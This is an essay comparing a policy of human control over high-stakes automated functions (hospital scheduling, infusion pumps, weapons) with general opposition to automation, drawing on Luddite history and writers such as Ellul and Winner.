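# Requiring human control of high-stakes automated functions versus opposing automation in general

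## The two policies and the terms they use

Automation means having a machine carry out a function that a person used to carry out, or otherwise would. When people object to it, an employer or a government can respond with one of two policies. One is to oppose automation in general, whatever the machine does. The other is to allow automation but require a person to keep control of functions in which a mistake could kill someone or take away their livelihood. People can easily confuse the two because supporters of both talk about keeping humans in control.

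A hospital could automate both its staff rota and its drug dosing. Software for the rota already exists. *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (Shia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared six months of schedules made by hand with six months of schedules made with the help of software, for 156 nurses at a 671-bed teaching hospital in Taiwan. The time spent on a monthly schedule fell from 32 hours to 6, and the error rate fell from 18.3% to 4.8%. Novices made up 27% of the nurses but had worked 42% of the night shifts; with the software, their share fell to 27%. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have had other causes.

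Automation of dosing has not gone as far. More than 70% of hospital patients receive drugs or fluids into a vein, commonly from an electronic infusion pump. Mamdani, Walker and colleagues (2026) knew of no AI algorithm yet in use inside a pump. Their paper, *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, reports the views of a panel of hospital pharmacists and informatics specialists. The panel proposed some algorithms, including software that would adjust an infusion by itself, within limits, as the patient's condition changed.

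A general opponent of automation would refuse both systems, even though in the Taiwanese case this means more hours of clerical work and perhaps more night shifts for novices. Someone who wants human control of high-stakes functions would generally let software write the rota but require a person to control the dose. However, both systems include high-stakes and low-stakes functions. Shia and colleagues built in rules that the rota software may never break, including a minimum number of staff on each shift and at least eleven hours' rest between shifts. If someone sets the minimum for intensive care too low, patients can die, as they can from a wrong dose. Dosing also includes some fairly harmless chores, such as keeping track of which ward has which pump.

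So the second policy has to be applied function by function, and even a rota involves several functions. The review *Digital Innovations in Nursing Workforce Management* found hospitals and researchers using different tools for forecasting how many nurses a ward will need, allotting shifts and advising managers.

### What the terms cover

A function is one task within a job or system, such as choosing a dose, braking a train or dismissing a worker. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design guidance from the US aviation regulator, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function "formerly carried out by a human". The word "formerly" is a little narrow because it leaves out work that no person ever did, such as recalculating an infusion every few seconds all night. A pump that did this would still be doing a nurse's kind of work, so the definition used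 here also includes functions that a person would otherwise carry out. Automation does not require AI. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor, also counts decisions by fixed rules and ordinary programmed logic as automated.

A high-stakes function is one in which an error can cause death, serious injury, loss of liberty or livelihood, or irreversible harm. The definition is based on the severity of possible errors, regardless of their frequency, so a machine that almost never errs may still be performing a high-stakes function. Whether its good record should exempt it from human control is a separate policy question.

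General opposition is the refusal of automation or modern technology whatever function it performs. A nurse who rejects rota software because it is unfair and a pump because it is unreliable is not a general opponent, because her objections would no longer apply if engineers fixed those faults. General opposition is often called Luddism after the Luddites, English machine breakers of the early nineteenth century, who may or may not have held this view.

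### Control of operation and control of adoption

Much of the confusion between the policies comes from the word "control", which can refer to operation or adoption. Control of operation is a person's power to direct, check, change or stop what a machine does while it is in use. Control of adoption is the power of workers, citizens or governments to decide whether, and on what terms, anyone introduces the machine. A nurse who can stop a pump has control of its operation but may have no say in its adoption. A staff council that can veto the purchase of pumps has control of adoption, even if none of its members knows how to stop one.

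When nurses complain about a lack of control, it is often unclear whether they mean control of the scheduling software's operation or a say in the decision to adopt it. According to *Exploring nurse perspectives on AI-based shift scheduling*, nurses with little control over their shifts report more stress and less job satisfaction, and may come to see the schedule as unfair. A manager who hears "we have no control over our shifts" could let nurses change next week's rota, which is control of operation. That will not help much if they meant that nobody asked them before the hospital bought the software.

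Official texts also mix the two kinds. European Union guidance on AI, as *Human Agency and Oversight* sets it out, describes an arrangement called "human-in-command", in which people oversee a system's overall activity, including its economic and social effects, and can decide when and how to use it. Deciding when to use a system comes close to control of adoption, but the guidance lists this arrangement beside others for supervising a system already at work. The EDPS defines human oversight as active monitoring by at least one person who can evaluate the system's decisions and intervene. This definition is about operation, but the EDPS later recommends giving workers' representatives "a seat at the table" when employers design and deploy systems for hiring or managing staff, which is a say over adoption. It presents this as a way to give the human overseers the right motives, although workers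 might well want it for its own sake.

### Allocating functions one by one

The idea that designers can assign each function separately to a person or a machine comes from engineering. Its classic statement is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), in which ten psychologists advised the US government on the future of air traffic control. The report began with four possible systems: full automation, automation with a human monitor, semi-automatic machinery with people performing the critical functions, and human controllers with better equipment. The third is more or less what advocates of human control ask for today.

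They drew up two lists to help designers choose between people and machines. They judged people better at detecting faint light and sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from many cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly, applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively, calculating, and doing many things at once.

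Fitts and colleagues wisely qualified the lists by saying that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would build. They wrote that no one had succeeded in making a machine reason inductively, but the Taiwanese rota software learned from 1,872 past records to predict how much work each nurse could take on, which is at least a modest form of inductive reasoning. If the reason for keeping a person in a function is that people do it better, that reason no longer holds once machines do it equally well, but better machines don't weaken the argument that a person ought to answer for the result.

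The 1951 report by Fitts and colleagues is awkward for anyone who trusts human supervision, because it concludes that people monitor poorly in tasks with long idle stretches. They grow bored and sometimes fall asleep, and a controller who has not been following the traffic cannot take over sensibly in an emergency. Fitts and colleagues proposed that machines check people instead, for instance with equipment that made it impossible to assign two aircraft to the same block of space. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, expected disagreement on this point and thought experiments could settle it. Hospitals now use both kinds of monitoring. An infusion pump's software warns a nurse who enters a dose outside preset limits, and the nurse watches the pump.

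The lists also don't establish who should do the job, because Fitts and colleagues set aside the cost of automation and the length of a controller's career. The EDPS warns of a "MABA-MABA trap" (for "men are better at, machines are better at"), the assumption that people and machines will complement each other once each has the right tasks. Its example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose makers left routine adjustments of the stabiliser to software and unusual situations to pilots. The pilots had too little information and training to override the software in an emergency, and two aircraft crashed.

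Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled undersea vehicles, distinguished ten levels of automation, whereas Fitts's lists assigned each function to either a person or a machine. At level 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At level 2 the computer offers options, at level 3 it recommends one, and at level 4 it selects one, which the person may or may not act on. At level 5 it carries out its choice if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person time to stop it. From level 7 the computer acts first and reports afterwards. It always reports at level 7, but at level 8 it reports only on request, and at level 9 only if its program determines that the person should know. At level 10 the program also determines whether to act.

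The scale is less useful for choosing policies because it gives a whole system one number and puts automation and human control at opposite ends, so more of one appears to mean less of the other. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens partly addressed this by splitting a task into four stages that designers can automate to different levels: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting.

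Drug dosing shows why the stages are useful, because "automated dosing" could describe any of three arrangements. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* describes calculators in some American hospitals that guide nurses on how to change a heparin or insulin infusion. The computer analyses and advises, and the nurse chooses. Other hospitals automate the step from choice to action. *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* describes a system in which a prescriber orders the drug, a pharmacist approves the order, and a barcode scan sends the settings to the pump for a clinician to review and accept. This cuts manual keystrokes by about 86%. In the third arrangement, software would adjust the dose by itself. Only this one would cover all four stages and transfer the choice of dose from a person to a machine.

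### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses simpler terms, which describe a person as "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) suggests that "loop" may come from control theory, where a system repeatedly measures its own state and adjusts itself towards a target. For example, an insulin pump would run such a loop if it repeatedly read a patient's blood sugar and adjusted the dose.

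Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which concerns weapons, gives the clearest definitions. With a human in the loop, a robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects targets and delivers force under the oversight of an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it does both without human input. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter on medical devices from a society of regulatory specialists, draws the same distinctions as direct control, supervisory control and no control. It adds that a hybrid device can give the user direct control of some functions and no control of others. A pump, for example, could be a hybrid device.

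The boundaries are less clear than the definitions suggest. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as out of the loop if supervision is too limited for the override to mean much, and the medical chapter classes a system as "no control" if the user cannot intervene in time. By either standard, a person at a screen with two seconds to react may be out of the loop even if officially described as on it. Writing about the US Defense Department in *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) acknowledges that the phrase is appealing as a simplified picture of how people relate to automated processes, but argues for meaningful human control, a more demanding standard under which the person must be able to change the outcome and answer for it.

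A person can also be "in the loop" with little real control, and the term alone doesn't show when this is the case. *Optimising ePrescribing in hospitals through the interoperability of systems and processes* quotes a manager at an American hospital as saying that, with its heparin pumps, all the nurse has to do now is "click and say, yes, I accept". The manager meant this as praise, since nurses no longer mistype the settings. But if nurses click without looking, they have only nominal control, meaning that they are formally in charge but in practice approve whatever the machine produces.

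Some automated systems are designed to keep the person out of the loop. Methnani and colleagues give the example of driver-assistance systems that override the driver to avoid a collision because human reactions are too slow. Braking is a high-stakes function, so high stakes alone do not determine whether a person should be in the loop.

### Remedies and the objections they answer

Between a ban and a free hand for the machine lie several remedies. The table runs from the broadest to the narrowest.

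| Remedy | What it requires | Objection it answers | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may use a machine for this | A machine should never do this, however well it performs | No software may set a dose |
| Slow or tax | Employers must wait or pay before they automate | Change is outrunning people's ability to adjust, or owners keep all the gains | The hospital pays a levy when it automates the rota |
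| Reserve the post | An employer must keep a person in the job, whether or not that makes the function safer | People will lose their work | The hospital keeps its rota clerks |
| Require a human decision | A person decides; the machine may inform | A machine should not judge a person, or nobody answers for the result | A prescriber chooses the dose |
| Require approval | The machine proposes and waits for a person's consent | The machine may get this particular case wrong | A nurse accepts the pump's settings |
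| Require monitoring | The machine acts while a person watches and can stop it | The machine may fail in conditions its designers did not foresee | A nurse answers the pump's alarms |
| Allow appeal | The machine's decision stands unless someone contests it | People cannot get a wrong decision put right | A nurse contests her shifts before a manager |

Bans, taxes and reserved posts control whether automation is adopted, and the other four control how it operates. A ban need not express opposition to automation in general. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, but it asks states to ban one function, selecting and engaging targets without real human control. It does not propose to prohibit remote-controlled drones, although its definition of a robot includes them.

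Requiring a human decision and requiring human approval look alike on an organisation chart, but the difference can matter legally. The European guidance refers to a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" when it has legal or similarly significant effects. A manager who signs whatever the software recommends has arguably made no decision. The EDPS says that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were operating on its own.

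Appeal is the lightest of the remedies. Methnani and colleagues treat the right to contest a decision, which European data protection law protects, as part of human control. Appeal suits functions whose errors someone can reverse, such as shift scheduling, where a nurse can contest a run of night shifts and get the next month changed. It does not suit drug dosing, because an appeal cannot undo an overdose.

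A remedy can also be in place and do little. Alarm monitoring is the hospital's standard safeguard for pumps, but in one study that Mamdani and colleagues cite, intensive care staff faced an average of 45.5 alarms per patient per hour from all devices, and only 7.6% of the pump alarms were true.

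## Finding out what machine breakers objected to

The Luddites broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816, but breaking a machine is weak evidence of what someone has against it, because people also destroy property when their grievance is with its owner. *The machine breakers* (Hobsbawm, 1952) reports that in 1802 the shearmen of Wiltshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, burned the hay-ricks and kennels of unpopular employers.

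What protesters spared is better evidence. Hobsbawm notes that Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 left alone spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer and destroyed the larger ones, which suited only factories. The demands protesters made in letters, petitions and negotiations are a second kind of evidence. A third is what would have ended the protest. Protesters objected to the machines themselves if only removing them would have ended it, and to the terms on which employers used them if higher pay would have ended it with the machines still running. Each kind of evidence can mislead, since people break what they can reach, ask for more than they expect and stop when soldiers arrive, so it is best to use all three.

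### Nottinghamshire

The first Luddites were framework knitters, who made stockings and lace on the stocking frame, a knitting machine that was already more than two centuries old. They earned their living on it, so they could hardly have opposed it. Most rented their frames and worked in villages for merchants called hosiers, who paid by the piece.

Randall (2006), in *Engines of Mischief*, traces the trouble to three connected grievances. Piece rates were falling along with demand. Outsiders had bought frames to rent out, which drew more people into the trade, while more women and apprentices were working for less. And some hosiers had begun using wide frames to make flat cloth that was cut up and sewn into stockings. These "cut-ups" took much less skill to make than stockings knitted as a tube, and the knitters thought them shoddy. The knitters did not object to using wide frames for pantaloons,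 which had been made on them for years.

The early attacks were selective. At the start of 1811, knitters in the village of Arnold removed the jack-wires from frames making cut-ups, which stopped the frames without lasting damage. On 11 March a crowd there broke fifty frames. In November attackers at Bulwell broke into a hosier's house after gunfire had killed one of them. They smashed all his wide frames and, in revenge, his furniture, but left his standard frames alone. Later attacks were less selective. Luddites began breaking frames on which knitters worked for less than the agreed piece rates, and some operated by women. When one hosier tried to cart his frames back to the city, they stopped the cart and smashed all the frames.

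The knitters' demands are consistent with their early targets. Marxists Internet Archive's *The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces a declaration of 1 January 1812 from "Ned Lud's Office, Sherwood Forest", named after the movement's probably mythical leader. The knitters threatened frames that made any of a list of "spurious articles", frames whose owners paid below the agreed prices, and frames whose operators were paid in goods instead of coin. A hosier could therefore keep his machines if he changed what he made on them and what he paid. The knitters cited as their authority the charter that Charles II had granted their company in 1663. Binfield (2004), in *Luddites and Luddism*, explains that the charter gave the company power to search workshops, supervise quality and prosecute people who sold substandard goods.

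The knitters asked for much the same in their lawful campaign. In February 1812, 106 deputies met in Nottingham and passed resolutions, which Luddite Bicentenary's *17th February 1812* (2012) reprints. They blamed the war with France first. They condemned cut-ups, asked for marks showing the quality of stockings, and wanted employers to pay for net by a standard count and in money. They also wanted Parliament to prohibit certain flimsy nets or, failing that, to require a stamp on every net showing its real quality. They did not ask anyone to remove a frame.

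The timing of the attacks also gives some evidence of what would have ended them. On 26 March 1811 the hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings, and the summer was quiet. Violence fell again in December after further offers, then resumed once it was clear that many hosiers would ignore them. This fits a dispute over terms, although trade and food prices were also changing, and Binfield partly blames a bad harvest for the autumn attacks.

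### Parliament's answer

The government understood fairly well what the knitters wanted. In December 1811 The London Gazette's *A Proclamation* accused stocking makers of rioting to make employers comply with "certain Regulations prescribed by themselves" about work. Richard Ryder, the Home Secretary, told MPs in February that the riots had no cause beyond disputes between masters and journeymen, according to Hansard's *Commons Chamber*. He still asked for the death penalty, saying that rioters had broken nearly 1,000 frames and that the existing punishment of fourteen years' transportation had not deterred them.

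Parliament's *Frame Breaking Act* of 20 March 1812 made it a capital crime to destroy a stocking or lace frame, or to enter a building by force intending to destroy one. It was to last until March 1814. Anyone who had another person's frame at home had to report damage to the owner within 24 hours and go before a magistrate within 48. The Act covered hosiery and lace machinery but did not mention shearing frames or power looms, so its penalties applied to the protesters who objected least to machines.

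George Coldham, Nottingham's town clerk, had warned that his informants would stop talking if their evidence could hang a man. Randall thinks the Act was useless for prosecutions but, together with more troops, frightened the region into an uneasy quiet. The knitters went back to petitioning and collected over 10,000 signatures within days for a bill to regulate their trade. Their leader, Gravener Henson, thought their only opponents were "Dr Smith's Disciples", meaning believers in Adam Smith's free markets. In July the House of Lords rejected the bill, and Lord Sidmouth hoped that nobody would propose such a principle again.

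### Yorkshire

Yorkshire's croppers had a different problem, because the machines they attacked did the croppers' own work. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its raised surface, or nap, with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The gig mill raised the nap by machine, and the shearing frame then cut it with much less skilled labour.

Yorkshire workers had complained about machinery before. In the Leeds Intelligencer's *A Petition Against Machinery by Yorkshire Cloth Workers, 1786*, the petitioners told merchants and clothiers that scribbling machines, which prepared wool for spinning, had put thousands of workers out of work. The croppers could also invoke a statute of Edward VI that prohibited the gig mill. They and their allies lobbied Parliament to keep the old regulations, but the larger manufacturers campaigned for repeal and won it in 1809. More owners then installed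 shearing frames, and in February 1812 the croppers began to break them.

Their letters were very different from Nottingham's lists of prices and fabrics. One, signed by "Ned Ludd Clerk", told a Mr Smith near Holmfirth to pull down "those detestable Shearing Frames" by the end of the following week or 300 men would come to destroy them. It named no rate of pay that would let him keep them. James Brook of Honley had already dismantled his shearing frame when the Luddites arrived, but they smashed it anyway and left his hand shears undamaged. According to Hansard, a parliamentary committee likewise found that rioters had particularly attacked manufacturers who used shearing frames. But at Francis Vickermann's workshops in Huddersfield, the Luddites destroyed thirty pairs of shears, the croppers' own tool, which looks more like an attempt to punish an employer than opposition to a machine.

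By early April most small masters had taken their frames down or lost them, which left the big mills, whose owners could defend them. On 12 April William Cartwright and a party of soldiers fought off an attack on his mill at Rawfolds, and two attackers died. Later that month Luddites shot dead another mill owner, William Horsfall. In January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men after trials at York, according to The National Archives' *Record revealed*.

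A better shearing frame would probably not have satisfied the croppers, since it would have replaced them faster. Their complaint therefore seems different from the knitters' complaint about cut-ups, although Binfield mentions that shearing frames could not match the quality of hand-cropped cloth.

### Lancashire and Cheshire

In the cotton districts the main target was the steam-powered loom, which by 1811 could weave coarse calico at a profit and threatened the handloom weavers who worked at home. Weavers first tried and failed to negotiate limits on its use with the manufacturers. In April 1812 crowds attacked weaving factories in Stockport, Middleton and elsewhere. On 24 April rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms.

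A letter to Thomas Garside, a Stockport manufacturer, is the clearest statement of hostility to particular machines from any of the three regions. The writer, "General Justice", had no wish to do Garside "the Least Injury", but promised to destroy dressing machines (which prepared yarn for the power looms) and steam looms "Let Who Will be the Owners". Anger with a particular employer would not explain this threat. After two attacks on their mill at Middleton, Daniel Burton and Sons gave the crowds what they wanted by announcing that they would stop working their looms.

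The crowds' motives are harder to determine. Food prices had soared, and many of the same people were seizing food that month. Randall counts only two cotton workers among the men killed after the second attack on Burton's; the others were miners, a baker, a joiner and a glazier. In a handbill printed in Manchester that spring, which appears in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, an anonymous writer asked the colliers how machinery could injure them when steam engines burned coal. The question was fair, although a miner could support a neighbour's trade or be angry about the price of bread.

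Hobsbawm tentatively counts the 1826 riots against the power loom among the few really widespread outbreaks of machine breaking. He adds that merchants and woollen manufacturers in Rossendale, a Lancashire valley, had passed resolutions against power looms some years before workers smashed them, so workers were not the only people who wanted to keep the looms out.

### "They were not against technology"

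Modern defenders of the Luddites often say that they were not against technology, and it is true that no group in the three regions set out to destroy machinery in general. The claim is also often taken to mean that the Luddites objected only to how employers used machines. That fits Nottinghamshire well, but the Yorkshire croppers wanted shearing frames gone and the Lancashire weavers wanted steam looms gone.

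Two quotations have helped to spread the broader claim, and Slow Media's *Machinery hurtful to Commonality* uses both. Its title phrase, which it takes from "a letter written by Luddites in 1812", is probably genuine. Historians usually trace the phrase to the Yorkshire letter to Mr Smith, as part of a demand for an Act of Parliament, though Randall's extract from that letter does not include it. If they are right, the writer meant shearing frames. The phrase shows that he distinguished harmful machines from others, but he wanted the harmful ones put down however their owners used them.

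The other quotation is more doubtful. Slow Media credits the Nottingham Review of 1811 with explaining that workmen disliked certain machines "because of the use to which they were being put", and not because they were machines or were new. The past-tense wording reads like a later historian's summary. In the Review's actual report of 6 December 1811, as Randall transcribes it, Luddites were breaking frames "not for being upon any new construction" but because the goods made on them were worthless, "deceptive to the eye" and disreputable to the trade. The paraphrase turns one trade's complaint about quality into a philosophy of technology.

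Three weeks before the genuine version appeared in the Review, the Nottingham Journal had reported that the knitters were attacking a type of frame "of a new construction" which they expected to harm them. The Review was probably nearer the truth, since knitters had long used wide frames for other goods, but people in Nottingham at the time disagreed about what the Luddites had against the frames.

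### What historians dispute

Hobsbawm, who rejected the view that machine breakers were blindly resisting progress, distinguished two kinds of machine breaking. In one, workers with no special hostility to machines damaged an employer's property to win concessions, which he called "collective bargaining by riot". He placed the Midland Luddites in this group. Knitters scattered across dozens of villages could not easily picket, but breaking frames kept strike-breakers from using them. In the other kind, workers were hostile to labour-saving machines, though he thought this hostility was weaker and more selective than legend suggests. Printers accepted power presses after 1815 with little trouble, and coal miners accepted new methods that left the hewer's position untouched.

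E. P. Thompson, in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), saw Luddism as a "quasi-insurrectionary movement" that arose as the state abandoned laws protecting workers and imposed free markets on people who thought them unjust. Malcolm Thomis, in *The Luddites* (1970), found little connection with revolution and described people who broke machines as "a deliberate, calculated policy". The two disagree mostly about politics. Randall thinks the mix of industrial protest, radicalism and revolutionary plotting varied by time and place, and the difference between Nottingham's price lists and Yorkshire's later raids for arms supports him.

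Economic historians such as Joel Mokyr put more weight on hostility to the machines themselves. They argue that workers have a sound reason to block a machine that makes their skills worthless, even if the rest of society gains. This explains the croppers' actions better than bargaining does, because the croppers had nothing to bargain for once the frames were running.

Hobsbawm could reply that even the croppers objected to losing their work and standing, not to the machine "as such". That is true, but hardly anybody hates a machine for no reason, so the claim is too easy to defend. Someone choosing a policy needs to know whether the machine could have stayed on other terms, as it could in Nottinghamshire but probably not in Yorkshire. Hobsbawm's printers also fit Mokyr's account, since the power press did not threaten them the way the shearing frame threatened croppers.

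### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The best statistical evidence comes from a later protest. Between 1830 and 1832, farm labourers and village craftsmen acting in the name of a fictional "Captain Swing" took part in more than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on authorities. They attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-powered one about ten times.

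In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning the machines, added those listed in farming surveys, and compared the results with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. After adjusting for population density, distance from the first riot and other differences, they found that each additional machine was associated with 0.35 to 0.39 more riots.

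This comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type, which affected the adoption of machines but, they assumed, had no other connection with unrest. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with more clay had fewer machines and fewer riots, but before 1830 they had no less unrest than others. Using this method, they estimated that one extra machine led to 6.4 to 6.6 more riots.

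That estimate is hard to take literally, because it is more than fifteen times the simpler one and the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Caprettini and Voth attribute the gap partly to patchy records, since threshing machines had been advertised in only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked one. They also assume that soil affected riots only through the machines, although wheat farming may have changed winter work in other ways. The evidence that machines increased unrest is much stronger than the evidence for how much they increased it.

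The link between machines and riots does not by itself show what the labourers objected to, because the count combines machine breaking with arson and other riots. The link was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families had kept animals. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive. The results fit the explanation that labourers objected to losing winter wages, since that loss would have mattered less to those with other ways to support themselves.

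Many farmers and magistrates seem to have understood this. Hobsbawm quotes a magistrates' clerk in Wiltshire who reported that farmers were putting their machines out for the crowd to destroy. Magistrates elsewhere advised farmers to stop using their machines, until Lord Melbourne, the Home Secretary, told them that machines deserved the law's protection as much as any other property. *Rage Against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the affected areas. The 2020 article does not repeat this finding, so it is uncertain how long the rioters' success lasted.

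### What they wanted to control

Nearly all these protesters wanted control over the adoption of machines. Croppers, cotton weavers and the people who attacked threshing machines wanted to keep particular machines out of their trades. The Nottinghamshire knitters accepted the frame but wanted a say in what hosiers made on it, whom they employed and what they paid. The old statutes and the royal charter mattered to them because both gave someone other than the machine's owner a say.

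They made almost no demands about who controlled the machines' operation. A knitter already controlled his frame, which made no stockings unless he worked it. The knitters came closest to such a demand when they called for enforcement of the Elizabethan law against employing workers who had not served a seven-year apprenticeship. Enforcement would have put a trained person at each machine, as many modern rules on human oversight do, but it would also have limited the number of knitters and so protected their pay. The quality marks they wanted would have let buyers check the stockings and net, but would not have given anyone a new power to stop a frame.

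This is not surprising, because the croppers and weavers feared machines that worked well, and giving someone the power to stop faulty ones would not have protected them. Even if Cartwright had put a cropper in charge of every shearing frame at Rawfolds, with authority to switch it off, most of the croppers outside would still have had no work.

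## Judging the case against automation in general

The croppers wanted to get rid of one machine. Opposing all automation takes a broader argument, which few people have sincerely made. Some of the writers whom critics call Luddites reject technology as such, some reject a particular kind of technology, and others reject only the terms on which its owners introduce it.

### Who holds the general view

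The plainest call to reject all machines comes from the English satirist Samuel Butler. In "Darwin among the Machines", published in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, he warned that machines were evolving faster than people and urged readers to destroy them all. In his later novel *Erewhon* (1872), the people of an imaginary country have destroyed most of their machines. But Butler added a preface in which he called the machine chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy", aimed at a book he would not name. The chapters are therefore poor evidence that he wanted people to destroy machines.

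Gandhi came closer to opposing automation in general, and he was sincere. In *Machinery*, a chapter of his 1909 book *Hind Swaraj*, he wrote that machinery "represents a great sin" and that Indians would do better to buy flimsy Manchester cloth than to build more mills. He later softened this view considerably. In a 1924 statement collected in *Gandhi on machinery (1919–47)*, he said he objected to "the craze for machinery, not machinery as such", because labour-saving machines enriched a few people and left thousands to starve. In 1936 he told a Japanese correspondent that it was a caricature to call him an enemy of the machine age.

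The French sociologist Jacques Ellul said he was not a general opponent, though he sounds like one. He wrote about "technique", meaning any method people adopt for efficiency, including bureaucracy, advertising and police work as well as machines. *The Technological Society* (Ellul, 1954) describes technique as taking over every part of life. In a foreword to the American edition ten years later, Ellul wrote that he had not set out to show that technique was bad, and he offered no remedy.

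*Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto* (1990), by the American psychologist Chellis Glendinning, declares that neo-Luddites "are not anti-technology". Glendinning favoured solar, wind and water power and organic farming, but she also wanted to dismantle nuclear, chemical, electromagnetic and computer technologies, genetic engineering, and television. Her disclaimer is therefore true, but it would make little difference in a hospital, which would lose its rota software, its infusion pumps and many of its drugs.

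Kirkpatrick Sale, a historian of the Luddites, opposed industrial technology on much the same scale. Utne Reader's *The Luddites are Back* quotes him as writing in 1995 that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", although he found the Unabomber's manifesto badly argued. The Unabomber was Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people with bombs and wanted the industrial system to collapse. Even Kaczynski exempted technology that a small community could maintain without outside help. Also in 1995, Sale bet Kevin Kelly, an editor at Wired, $1,000 that industrial civilisation would collapse by 2020. The referee they chose ruled that Sale had lost.

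The English novelist Paul Kingsnorth, who wrote *Against the Machine* (2025), is harder to classify. Resurgence's *Rerouting to find meaning* describes his "Machine" as a nexus of political, economic, cultural and technological power, so his target is broader than technology. According to Wayfare's *The AntiChrist Is Hiding Inside Your Smart Fridge*, he comes close to calling for revolution but settles on personal limits, with each reader choosing which technologies to refuse. That approach is meant for individuals and would be of little use to a hospital or a government.

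Gavin Mueller and Brian Merchant object to the terms on which owners introduce technology. Mueller's *Breaking Things at Work* (2021) is a Marxist defence of the Luddites. Muldoon (2021), in *Fully Decelerated Carbon-Neutral Luddism*, summarises the book's complaint that employers often bring in new technology to control workers, not to make their lives easier. Merchant's *Blood in the Machine* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the original Luddites for people who work under today's technology companies. RIT's interview *There's no shame being Luddite* gives the example of Hollywood's striking writers, who feared that studios would have AI draft a script and then pay them the lower fee for a rewrite. A rule on fees would meet that objection while letting the studios keep the software.

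Few people, then, actually oppose automation in general. Glendinning and Sale come closest to doing so as a policy, while the best argument for that position comes from Ellul and the American political theorist Langdon Winner, neither of whom adopted it.

### The argument from connected systems

Most complaints about a machine concern something the machine does. Ellul and Winner were more interested in what people must do to keep it running. Winner (1977), in *Autonomous Technology*, supplied most of the steps, which lead to general opposition like this:

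1. No machine works alone. A car needs fuel, roads, factories and mechanics, and people who want cars have to provide all of them. Winner called this the technological imperative.
2. People arrange their lives around the machine and give up older ways of doing the same thing. From then on they need it, and anyone who proposes to stop supplying electricity sounds malicious or mad.
3. Whatever people built for one machine makes the next one cheaper to adopt and harder to refuse. Textile machines needed coal and iron, which needed railways, which needed more coal and iron.
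4. Nobody can list these requirements in advance, so even a careful decision commits people to things they never considered.
5. By the time anyone asks who should control a particular function, the system around it has settled most of the answer. People who want a real choice must refuse earlier and more broadly.

Much of the argument's strength comes from not requiring any single machine to be harmful. A hospital pump that receives its settings from an electronic prescription, for example, needs electronic records, barcoded drugs and a reliable network. Once the hospital has bought these and employs nurses who have never worked out a drip rate by hand, it can hardly give up the pump, even though a nurse can still reject a single dose. Software that adjusts doses by itself will then look like a small upgrade. If automation usually arrives this way, a rule that a nurse must approve each dose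 protects human control over how the pump operates, but only after the hospital has lost control over whether to adopt it.

Winner also thought that people change their aims to suit the means they have, which, according to Mars Hill Audio, he called "reverse adaptation". For example, a ward that can measure how fast nurses silence alarms might start to judge nurses by their speed, whether or not that helps patients.

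Ellul added a claim that would rule out function-by-function policy. He argued that people could not keep the good uses of a technique and drop the bad ones, because a technique is already a set of rules for its own use, so the choice was "all or nothing". His main example was atomic energy. He argued that anyone who encouraged atomic research had to accept that the bomb would come before the power station, because the bomb was the easier problem.

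### Where the argument overreaches

Ellul's atomic example has not held up well. Canada, Germany and Japan have all run nuclear power stations without building a bomb, although they drew on knowledge from countries that had. Ellul also wrote that people necessarily use every technique as soon as they have it, yet governments have kept nuclear weapons for decades without using them in war. Techniques evidently come in groups, but people can sometimes use one without the others.

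Single controls can also remove a part that a whole system has come to depend on. Winner wished campaigners against aerosol propellants well but compared their work to treating symptoms. The propellants were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which damage the ozone layer, and manufacturers also relied on them for refrigerators and air conditioning. Ten years after his book, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out CFCs, and have since eliminated nearly all production. Ellul would have pointed out that industry replaced CFCs with other chemicals, some of which warm the climate and led to another treaty. That is a fair reply, but the second treaty shows people correcting the system again, which should not be possible if single controls always come too late.

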